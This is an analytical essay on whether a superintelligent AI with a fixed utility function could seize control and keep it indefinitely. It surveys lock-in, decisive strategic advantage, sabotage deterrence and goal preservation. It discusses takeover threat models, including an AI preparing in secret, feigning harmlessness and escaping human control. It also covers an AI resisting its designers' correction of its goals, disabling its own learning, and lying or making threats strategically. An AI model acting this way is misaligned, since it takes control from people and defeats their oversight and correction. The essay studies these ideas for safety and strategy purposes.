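# Whether an AI with a fixed utility function could stop competitors from appearing and keep control indefinitely

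## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and research. Some writers on the long-term future expect the first ASI to take control of the world, keep the goal it had at that moment, and prevent any competitor from arising. Others expect competition to continue, among many AIs or among the parts of one, and to keep changing their goals. If permanent control is possible, the goals of one or a few AIs could determine how life from Earth uses everything it ever reaches, whereas under continued competition those early goals would be one influence among many.

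The online post *intelligence or evolution* frames a closely related dispute as a choice between two explanations of how the future turned out. Either a capable agent wanted the outcome and brought it about, or selective forces favoured it without anyone trying to produce it.

### One ruler or a closed set

The claim comes in two forms. The essay *How singleton contradicts longtermism* gives the single-ruler form. In this form, the first AI to reach superintelligence treats every independent agent with different goals, including humanity, as a risk to its plans, and the most effective way to manage such a risk is to eliminate it. The AI therefore tries to prevent any agent it cannot fully control from emerging, or at least to keep such cases to a minimum.

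The closed-set form allows more than one AI to keep control. A commenter under *intelligence or evolution* argues that superintelligences can and will preserve their final goals, and that there will be no more of them than humans build before the first becomes strong enough to block new rivals. If three laboratories each build a superintelligence within a few months, and a fourth is still a year behind when the three become able to stop it, the set stays at three. The commenter expects either near-perfect cooperation or near-total competition among the members, and pictures a smallish number of AIs expanding as "a squabbling mess".

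In both forms of the claim, a "competitor" is an agent with goals of its own and enough power, or enough prospect of power, to contest control. Copies of the ruling AI and new models it builds are not competitors, however many there are, as long as they reliably pursue its goal.

### What it means for a utility function to be fixed

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. An agent with this function tries to choose the plan with the highest expected number, which it calculates by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability under that plan and adding up the results.

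An AI might have a utility function that depends only on how much of an island is forest. The function assigns 10 to a fully forested island, 6 to a half-forested one, and 0 to a bare one. Native trees will certainly cover half the island, so planting them has an expected utility of 6. An engineered, fast-growing tree has, on present evidence, a 50% chance of covering the whole island and a 50% chance of leaving it bare, so planting it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The AI plants native trees because they have the higher expected utility.

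Field trials then raise the engineered tree's chance of success to 70%. Its expected utility rises to 7, and the AI switches plans. Its behaviour has reversed, but its utility function has not moved, because only its beliefs changed. A fixed utility function is one that stays the same in this way while the agent learns, copies itself and builds successors. Now suppose instead that a fault raises the number for a half-covered island from 6 to 8. The AI goes back to native trees on exactly the same evidence, and by its original numbers it has given up an expected 7 for a certain 6. That is a change of goal. (Multiplying all three numbers by ten would alter no choice at all, so what has to stay fixed is the pattern of preferences among gambles, whatever digits the machine happens to store.)

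A fixed utility function may still allow flexible behaviour. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which analyses whether advanced AI would make very stable institutions possible, gives examples of goals that such an institution might preserve, including enforcing a ban on certain weapons, ensuring that a civilisation makes its decisions democratically, and always doing what a particular group of humans would have wanted. An AI with the democratic goal might reverse its policies after every vote without any change in its utility function.

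Finnveden and colleagues also note that an AI could have goals without an explicit utility function that is cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. Humans seem to spread their values over many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. For an AI built that way, "fixed utility function" is an idealisation, meaning that its goals stay the same across all the choices that matter.

### Singletons and multipolar outcomes

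The usual word for a single ruler is "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach, but many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

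In a November 1998 e-mail, before he had settled on a definition, Bostrom wrote that a singleton could have a single mind or contain many independent ones, and he left open which global goal it would serve. His later examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that enforces itself once enough agents follow it. Bostrom argues that all of these can solve global coordination problems. A machine singleton might be almost invisible to its inhabitants and act only to guarantee security or a few other background conditions.

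By this definition, a singleton can stop competitors for as long as it remains a singleton. It is an open question whether an AI could become one and stay one. Bostrom's definition does not require permanence, but he writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in the right way. His "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, which he thought more likely true than not. The hypothesis does not mention AI or a fixed goal, so a world republic that changed its aims every century would confirm it without supporting the claim about AI.

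A multipolar outcome is a world in which several agents hold power and none rules the rest. A closed set of ASIs that tolerate or fight one another is multipolar. If they bind themselves to decide the largest questions jointly, they become a singleton made up of several minds, so there is no sharp line between the two forms of the claim.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is about how predictable the long-run future has become, whoever is in charge. As Finnveden and colleagues use the term, an important feature of that future is locked in when notable uncertainty about how it will turn out gives way to a much smaller set of possibilities with non-trivial probability. If ten value systems each had a 10% chance of prevailing, an event that raised one of them to 95% would be a lock-in. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats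 things like the weather as random. Human extinction would be a lock-in. Permanent division would be too, if independent groups sent colonists in different directions and made global coordination impossible for good, and it would rule out a singleton.

Finnveden and colleagues' narrower term, global value lock-in, fits the present claim more closely. Before lock-in, powerful actors might adopt any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt values from outside it. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for shorter periods that last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is, such as a lock-in that ends when the civilisation meets aliens after a billion years. "Indefinitely" is best read similarly, as having no built-in end.

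Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in in terms of probability, whereas Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it as key aspects of a civilisation's future being almost impossible to change. Whether change counts as "impossible" depends on whose abilities one considers. An AI with a fixed utility function might be technically able to rewrite its goal but never want to, and it is unclear whether change is then "impossible". A definition in terms of probability avoids this problem but, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled views of a thoughtful society that remains open to changing its mind.

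Lock-in also covers much more than rule by an AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes human regimes that could use AI to identify dissenters, staff themselves with permanently loyal supporters, or make commitments that bind indefinitely. Lock-in can also be partial. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century. He expects most of that reduction to come from causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

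### Three scenarios for the values of future AIs

The terms combine in different ways, and three scenarios mark out the main possibilities.

The sole-maximiser scenario is the single-ruler form of the claim. In this scenario, self-improvement is concentrated in the first system to reach human-level intelligence. At some point the system becomes a consistent maximiser of one utility function and works out how to improve itself without changing that function. It then uses its abilities to shape the reachable universe to maximise that function.

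Under perfect delegation, improvement is just as rapid but spreads across a whole economy. Many AIs design successors, which design their own successors, and each generation shares its makers' values exactly, so the initial distribution of values persists. If AIs with one goal start with 60% of the power and AIs with another goal have 40%, the division stays near 60 to 40 however many generations follow. The closed-set form is similar, except that the incumbents also keep out agents with new goals.

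Both forms of the claim fail under continuing competition. Improvement again spreads across many AIs, but they cannot be sure of building successors that share their values. Values keep changing, partly because of their starting distribution, random drift, and the fact that some values help their holders gain power.

Values and competition decouple when what agents value no longer affects how much power they gain, which happens in the other two scenarios but not in continuing competition. Today the two are coupled. For example, a firm that puts its founder's hobbies ahead of its customers tends to lose power to its rivals. Decoupling happens under a sole maximiser because it has no rivals, and under perfect delegation because agents with any values can compete equally well and pass those values on intact. The main reason to expect the coupling to last is that agents less concerned with keeping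 their successors faithful might expand faster.

### The argument in steps

Written out as premises, the claim runs as follows.

1. One AI, or a small group of AIs that arrive close together, gains a lead over everyone else large enough to take control of the world. (For a single AI, this is a decisive strategic advantage.)
2. Each ruling AI keeps its utility function unchanged while it learns, copies itself and builds successors.
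3. The rulers are able and willing to stop any other agent from growing strong enough to challenge them.
4. If there is more than one ruler, they reach a lasting settlement with each other, whether by merging, by agreement or by a stable balance of power.
5. Selection among the rulers' own copies, parts and successors does not gradually replace the original goals with others that spread more effectively.
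6. Nothing from outside, such as a natural catastrophe or an alien civilisation, brings the arrangement to an end.

Therefore the same goals, or the same small set of goals, remain in control indefinitely.

The single-ruler form does not need the premise about a settlement among equals, unless distance turns the AI's own far-flung parts into separate agents. But it needs a bigger lead, because one system must be ahead of every other, including a runner-up that started a few weeks later. In the closed-set form, the members only need to be jointly ahead of everyone outside the set. However, this form needs all six premises, and the premise about fixed goals must hold for every member, because a member whose goals drift is in effect a newcomer.

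A claim can be improbable even if each of its premises looks probable. If every premise had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all were true would be 53% for six premises and 59% for five. These figures are invented and don't show which form of the claim is more likely, because each form needs a different lead.

The outcome also depends on which premise fails. If no AI gains a sufficient lead, the world stays multipolar from the start. If a lone ruler keeps power but its goal drifts, the result is a singleton without value lock-in, in which the same agency governs for purposes its earlier self would have opposed. If competitors do appear, the old goals may survive, but only as one party's goals among several.

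Finnveden and colleagues start from a "dominant institution" rather than a race between AIs. This institution already has uncontested military and economic power and acts to keep it. They suppose that most of the world's powers might agree to set one up. They also assume only roughly human-level AI, because superintelligence does not seem important to their arguments. Their case for feasibility therefore covers keeping a goal and holding power, but not how one AI might get ahead of the rest.

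### Could, would and should

An AI could keep control indefinitely if some achievable design and set of resources would let it. Whether it would also depends on what people build, the AI's goals, and who reaches that capability first. Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss what is feasible, meaning technology that well-resourced actors could reasonably develop if they wanted to invest in stability. *How singleton contradicts longtermism* predicts that the AI will act to suppress others. Evidence that an AI could keep control supports this prediction only with extra premises about the AI's motives.

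One argument connecting the two relies on long periods of time. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it should be expected to enter one eventually. At one chance in a thousand per year, the probability is about 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. This reasoning assumes that the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero and that society does not leave the stable state. It also does not show which stable state society would enter, which could be permanent division among scattered colonies or rule by an AI.

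Bostrom writes that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". A good one could prevent arms races, wasteful races to colonize space, and evolutionary pressures with terrible results. A bad one would lack the correctives that operate among separate states today, where a stagnant country may lose ground to its neighbours, see its people emigrate, or learn from better examples abroad. Finnveden and colleagues count the lock-in of bad values as a possible existential catastrophe, but think some stability may be necessary to ensure it never happens. They find it plausible that a good institution would be stable against everything except a few sources of change that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Building such an institution might require some of the procedures a tyrant would use.

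## How the first superintelligence could get ahead of every rival

The claim starts from a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to let an AI take over the world. This advantage depends on who else is present, so an AI that could have taken over the world of the year 2000 would not have it in a world with five others like it.

Capability alone is also not enough. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, notes that the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still hold no decisive advantage, because different parties might control them. If a company sells its model to banks, armies and rival governments, the model may do most of the world's work, but its copies will serve conflicting goals. KatjaGrace considers this the usual outcome for new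 technologies. She adds that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to try to take power alone. The claim therefore requires that the lead belong to a single agent or to a group that acts together.

### How long a takeover takes

The first AI has to finish taking control before a rival can stop it. Let L be the time between when the first AI could begin a takeover and when a rival could block one, and let C be the time the takeover takes. The first AI wins outright only if L is greater than C. For example, a ten-day lead is more than enough if the takeover takes an afternoon, but not if it takes a year. For a closed set, L runs until the first outsider able to resist the members arrives.

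*Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's takeover scenario, in which the AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be harmless and escaping human control if it has to, and acts openly only at the end. Any secret preparation after the AI becomes able to start counts towards C. Bostrom lists six abilities that would help most: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls one of these a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. This test is hard to meet if a rival AI is three weeks behind, because the rival's capabilities count as part of that total.

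C also depends on the route. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale asks what materials each route needs and how long an actor would have to control the superintelligence to complete it. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons require a laboratory, but a cyberweapon requires only a computer. A rogue employee with a few hours of access might complete a route that needs only computers, but could not build an arms industry.

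In one forum exchange, a participant who expected the first superintelligent agent to capture the future estimated C from physics. Light takes about two-fifteenths of a second to travel the Earth's circumference, and other bottlenecks might stretch a takeover to minutes or hours. Two independent projects are very unlikely to finish within the same hour, so on this estimate almost any lead is enough. The other participant replied that attackers have to carry supplies to the fight, while defenders already have theirs there, and that defence might keep a moderate advantage even if both sides were as capable as possible.

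The first participant doubted that supply lines would matter at that level, since an attacker might angle light to make distant matter explode or form a working copy of the attacker. But the same participant granted that several powers could survive if progress were gradual and defense had a strong advantage, and illustrated this with a toy game. Suppose a player at level 10 can counter an attack from level 100, and all the players start within five levels of each other and advance one level per turn. It then makes no difference who reaches level 100 first, because the others are at 95 or above by then.

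Much of the disagreement was over what "superintelligence" meant. The estimate of minutes to hours was for an agent whose thinking is close to the best that physics allows. The reply described a more gradual path, in which one company automates AI research by 2030 or 2031, its competitors follow about a year later, and broadly superhuman AI arrives in 2035. An AI can be far better than the best humans at research and strategy and still fall well short of the physical limit. Such an AI might need factories, power stations and recruits, and C could then be months or years. The debater who argued that several powers would survive eventually conceded that the case depended heavily on agents falling short of the limit, but maintained that no optimal agent would exist yet when humans lost control.

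### Attack and defence on Earth

A commenter under KatjaGrace's summary cites Cortés and Pizarro as examples of small forces defeating large ones. Each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others reply that the Spaniards were also helped by hostages, accidental epidemics and many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo answers that an AI would have local help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end.

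If an attacker can recruit its army from the people it intends to rule, C may be short even for an AI with no factories of its own. The conquests are weaker evidence about L, because no neighbour of the Aztecs or Incas had weapons only a few months behind Spain's, while a leading AI might have several rivals that close behind it.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but never turned it into world rule. One of KatjaGrace's commenters thinks it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while building more bombs. Another points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and suggests that it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. C may therefore have been longer than L even with a four-year lead.

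The United States may also have been unwilling to take the risk. A third commenter argues that it would have refused a 50% chance of global dominance at a 50% risk of destruction, while an AI without risk aversion might accept. The choice depends on the utility function. If an AI assigns 1,000 to control of everything, 10 to the present state and zero to destruction, the gamble has an expected utility of 500, compared with 10 for keeping the present state, so an AI that maximises expected utility takes it.

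*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questions whether a large gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. Bostrom notes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before it and had no such effect. A superintelligence might stand to us as a human does to a mouse, or only as an elephant does to a mouse. This doesn't rule out a takeover, but an AI with a wide lead on tests of reasoning might have only a small advantage in a fight.

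### What a lead is worth as growth speeds up

The leader's advantage in capability at any moment depends on how both sides are growing. For example, two AIs might follow the same path, one four months behind the other, with the capability of each measured by a single number, x.

If a leader and a follower both grow exponentially with the same doubling time, the leader is stronger by a factor of 2^(lag / doubling time). With a four-month lag, the leader is 2^(4/4) = 2 times as strong if the doubling time is four months, and 2^(4/1) = 16 times as strong if it is one month. The ratio stays constant for as long as the growth lasts. Faster growth on both sides therefore increases the leader's relative advantage, even if neither does anything to the other.

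Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement in an AI's capability as optimisation power (the quality-weighted effort going into the work) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists further improvement). Once the AI does the work itself, effort rises with its capability. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in step with capability, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. In the linear case, the follower has two-thirds of the leader's capability after one year and 93% after five, so the leader's relative lead shrinks.

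If recalcitrance falls as capability x rises, growth accelerates. When recalcitrance is 1/x, the rate of improvement is dx/dt = x². The solution is x = 1/(T − t), where T is the date when capability would become infinite under this equation. A follower on the same curve four months later has x = 1/(T + 4 − t), with time in months. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + 4/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T.

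| Time left before T | Leader's strength relative to a follower four months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 5 times |
| 3 days | about 41 times |
| 1 day | about 121 times |

No real system reaches infinity, so the equation must stop holding before T. If both AIs then level off at the same physical ceiling, the follower catches up when it reaches that ceiling, four months after the leader. Accelerating growth therefore gives the leader a period of overwhelming superiority, but the leader gains permanent control only if it uses that period to disable the other project. Steady exponential growth gives the leader a lasting advantage, but one that may never be large enough to do this. If improvement keeps getting harder in step with capability, the advantage from even a lead of years gradually disappears.

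Bostrom gives an example in which the leading project pulls ahead late. It takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later on the same schedule is still three months from its own crossover when the leader reaches strong superintelligence. KatjaGrace remarks that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

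This arithmetic compares the leader with a single follower, but to take control the leader would have to outcompete the rest of the world combined. Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same summary, argues that small groups with new technology usually lose their advantage to larger ones. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he calls conceivable but unlikely. If the rest of the world were four months behind, the team's productivity would have to double about every nine days to produce that ratio. A project that already held 1% of the world's resources would need a ratio of about 100, which would require doubling about every 18 days.

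One commenter objects that the project would not need to outproduce the whole world, since it might only have to defeat selected armies or steal faster than others could create. Christiano replies that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments are more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm is to steal everyone else's. He does see one serious exception, which is that AI research could suddenly become the most valuable activity on Earth. The resulting revaluation could raise a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90%.

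### The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008, years before Bostrom's book, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether AI would produce such a jump. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts.

Yudkowsky imagined a state that develops working digital researchers one day before anyone else, in a world that already has advanced nanotechnology. Within an hour the researchers might upgrade themselves to 100,000 times human speed, and an hour later to a million times. At that speed they could do about 114 years of work each hour, or some 2,500 years of work in the rest of the one-day lead.

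In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson replied that people can frame any new technology as a war. He called total war "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because a group that believes its opponents want total victory will stop sharing and trading with them, which gives the opponents reason to do the same. He would rather firms seek profits and let themselves depend on one another, and he noted that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimated the advantage of being first.

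Yudkowsky answered, in "Singletons Rule OK" and in comments, that a technology is winner-take-all because of its own properties, regardless of people's attitudes toward it. On a smooth landscape of discoveries, no one pulls far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. On a somewhat steep one, a participant who hoards discoveries can dominate through compound growth, and sharing prevents this. On a landscape with cliffs, participants may share everything up to some date, and then one of them makes a further discovery that would let it take over the world. Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy can occur only on the somewhat steep landscape. Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology there and AI on the landscape with cliffs.

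He also used decision theory to explain why an AI would use that option. If sharing technology and trading are worth 10 to an AI and taking over the universe is worth 1,000, it chooses the takeover. Hanson did not dispute what an AI that saw itself in a total war would do, but he wanted a reason to expect the cliff.

Hanson's best evidence was the career of Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It had a head start on one of the most powerful technologies of the century and an explicit plan to use its tools to improve its tools, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ones. In "Stuck In Throat", he said the hardest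 part of Yudkowsky's view to believe was that an AI could go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in under a week. Such an AI would grow far faster than any earlier trend suggested, and far faster than rival teams could react.

Hanson also wrote that unequal resources, cumulative advantage and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gap between competitors, while information leaks, shared standards and mutual dependence narrow it. He accepted that today's form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, but pointed out that farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

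Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into improving the competitor itself. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world while Engelbart's team did not. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI can redesign the mechanism that does the designing. This is Yudkowsky's strongest point, because none of the cases on Hanson's side has that ability.

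The argument describes a mechanism but gives no measured rate. Hanson's cases involve people who trade, talk and change jobs, so they are a better guide to the years before machines do the research than to the years after. James Miller, who contributed a guest post to the debate, suggested that the two sides were discussing different periods, and that a long stretch in which no group dominates might be followed by an intelligence explosion in which one does.

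### Where the race stands

So far the race among AI developers has looked more like Hanson's picture. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps an index of AI capabilities. The lead on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. In September 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reported that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of its research pace.

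Leads of this size are small at current rates of growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that more computing power, better algorithms and better use of finished models were together improving the best systems as if training computation were growing more than 30-fold a year. At 30-fold, a four-month lag amounts to a factor of about 3 and a seven-week lag to about 1.6, both far below Christiano's threshold of 10,000 for a billion-dollar team.

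These figures are much weaker evidence about what happens once AI carries out all of the research. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. While AI supplies only a small share of research effort, even very rapid growth in AI effort adds little to the total. Suppose that human effort grows by 4% a year and AI effort grows tenfold. If AI supplies 1% of all research effort, the total grows by 13% in the next year. If AI supplies half, the total grows more than fivefold. We would therefore expect to see Anthropic's finding whether or not a sharp acceleration was coming.

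A short lead today could also become decisive later. On the dx/dt = x² curve, a leader seven weeks ahead would be 50 times as strong as its follower one day before T. Leads may also lengthen once AIs do the research, because the leader would employ fewer people who could take ideas to a competitor and might have less reason to release its best models. But the lead changes often, so it is hard to guess who would be in front when full automation begins. Several developers might reach it close together, which would favour the closed-set form of the claim over the single-ruler form.

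Governments may also take control of the race from the companies. Carl Shulman, who also took part in the 2008 debate, very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood what was at stake would leave such a project in private hands. Bostrom likewise expects states to monitor the leading projects and perhaps take them over, though he warns that officials might not notice in time and that small secret projects would be hard to find. If governments do step in, what matters is how far one state is ahead of another, and a state that is behind has ways to catch up that a company lacks.

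### Sabotage before the leader wins

A state that cannot catch up with the leader in AI may still be able to disrupt the leader's project. Mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed system of deterrence based on this threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes it as a situation in which no state would build a superintelligence, because its rivals would probably derail the attempt. They could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical strikes. They would do so because they fear both the technology itself and an opponent gaining a decisive strategic advantage. States would therefore slow each other's AI development instead of speeding it up, as they would in a race.

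Sabotage directly reduces L. If a strike costs the leader six months, a four-month lead becomes a two-month deficit, and the former runner-up becomes the obvious target. A commenter on KatjaGrace's summary cites Operation Opera, the 1981 Israeli air raid that destroyed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. A reactor is easier to destroy permanently than an AI project, which can keep copies of its work in many places.

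States might have strong reasons to act even without knowing exactly what they were trying to prevent. The commentary *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, by thezvi, mentions drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons, decisive cyberweapons and things nobody has imagined yet. Sufficiently strong AI could presumably also undermine nuclear deterrence, and a state that expected this would have reason to strike while its own threats still worked.

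*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out demanding conditions for this kind of deterrence. States need clear red lines that they can monitor and have communicated to each other. They must be able and willing to carry out an attack, such as corrupting a training run. Security at the main projects must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to watch progress and interfere. Governments may also fail to develop the methods in time, and it is uncertain whether they could sabotage the same project repeatedly.

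AI progress could push security out of that band. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If the leading projects also become highly resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable. A government that would readily corrupt a rival's training run may hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, and the rival may count on that hesitation.

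Rivals can watch for large training runs, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that such runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. But if most of the AI's gains come from a final burst of self-improvement on computers the project already owns, rivals might have only days between a clear warning and the project gaining a decisive advantage. A government that needs weeks to authorise an attack would then act too late.

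## How an AI could keep its utility function unchanged

An AI that has taken control of the world determines the long-run future only if it, its copies and its successors all keep its goal. The AI therefore needs both a reason and a way to keep its utility function unchanged, and the reason is much easier to establish.

### Why an AI would usually refuse a new goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving AIs would protect their utility functions from modification. An AI deciding whether to adopt a new goal has to use its present goal to compare the futures with and without the change.

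The forest-planting AI, for example, assigns 10 to a fully forested island and 0 to a bare one, and its best plan has an expected utility of 7. If it replaced this function with one that assigns 10 to every outcome, it would have no reason to plant anything, and the island would stay bare. The new function would assign 10 to the bare island, but the AI makes the choice using its present function, which assigns it 0. Keeping the present function has an expected utility of 7, so the AI keeps it.

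Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that changing an AI's goal is unusually harmful to its original goal because the change affects everything the AI does afterwards. If someone gave a book-loving AI the goal of burning books, it would work against its original aim. Omohundro therefore expects AIs to study themselves closely before rewriting their own code, and to make their goals explicit so that later versions keep them.

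Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems. In their model, an agent chooses at every step both an action and the utility function or decision rule it will use at the next step. Whether it keeps its goal depends on how it scores the future. Here are their three kinds of agent, applied to the island:

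| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing that a modified AI would act differently | 7 | 0 | Keep |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | 7 | 7 | Indifferent |
| Hedonistic | By whatever function it will have at the time | 7 | 10 | Replace |

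Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing AI that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it permanently set its utility to the maximum by typing a command instead of a move. A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that it would then stop trying to win.

A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will provably make only harmless changes to itself. If the agent now chooses optimally by its original utility function, handing over to a version that would act worse after some possible observation would lower the expected total utility, because every possible observation has some chance of occurring. The agent therefore picks a next version that is also optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each later version.

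The theorem does not cover tampering with observations, so a realistic chess agent might still rewrite the chessboard program to report wins. A realistic agent will also preserve its utility function even if the designers specified the wrong one, and will resist their attempts to correct it. An AI whose function is supposed to change as it learns human values may switch off its own learning.

A more serious limitation is that the agent has to be a perfect maximiser. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that sometimes choose an option slightly worse than the best one. Suppose the agent may lose at most ε in a single choice and has a discount factor γ, meaning that it multiplies the value of a reward by γ for each step the reward is delayed. After t steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss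 is ε/γ^(t−1), capped at the most there is to lose.

If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, an agent can attain a total discounted reward of at most 100. With ε at 0.01, the worst-case loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500, and the full 100 after about 920. The loss grows because discounting makes distant disasters look small, so an agent that overlooks small losses can accept a change that ruins its later performance. The loss grows more slowly if the agent discounts less. At γ = 0.999 and the same ε, the worst-case loss takes about 11,500 steps to reach the full attainable reward.

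Mistaken beliefs do not compound in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly for a slightly wrong utility function loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2 out of 100 in the same example, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and they assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any time and that nobody can correct it. Even so, an agent that wants to keep its goal may fail, because small errors in choosing its successors can add up to a large change.

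### When changing the goal pays

Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation. An AI might change a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards time during which the stored function is zero. An AI short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. An AI in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponent, which could deter an attack. Omohundro credits the deterrence case to Carl Shulman.

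Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extend the deterrence case to promises, bargaining and blackmail. They give three conditions that likely cover most changes of this kind. The AI must expect that changing its utility function will serve the original one better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

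In the simplest example, an AI gets a utility of 10 if Alice helps it and 3 if she doesn't, and it has promised her a reward that would lower its utility by 2. Once Alice has helped, the AI does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the AI gets 3. Now suppose the AI changes its utility function to subtract 5 for breaking a promise, and Alice can see the change. Giving the reward would leave the AI with 8, and withholding it would leave 5. Alice now trusts the AI and helps, so it ends up with 8 as measured by its original function.

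The AI could also get 8 without changing its goal, by handing the reward to a trusted third party before Alice acts. It needs a binding commitment, and rewriting its utility function is only one way to make one. Rewriting matters most where no court or neutral party can enforce an agreement, as might be true among superintelligences. Miller and colleagues argue that a reputation for honesty may not be enough, because an AI that can rewrite itself could cheat once and then restore trust by visibly changing its goal.

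An AI may not gain by changing its utility function to bargain better. For example, if two agents must divide $100 and get nothing unless they agree, an AI that would hate to receive less than $80 can expect an ordinary opponent to accept $20, but two such AIs would get nothing. If ordinary agents split the money evenly, the change increases an AI's average share only while fewer than 60% of opponents have made the same change. Immunity to blackmail is also hard to specify, because a rule against giving in to threats must distinguish a blackmailer from a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays.

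Even a commitment to honesty can leave an AI worse off. For example, an AI might defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one. If they cannot tell which it is, they only raid the fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, an honest AI loses 5 on average, while an AI known to lie loses 2.

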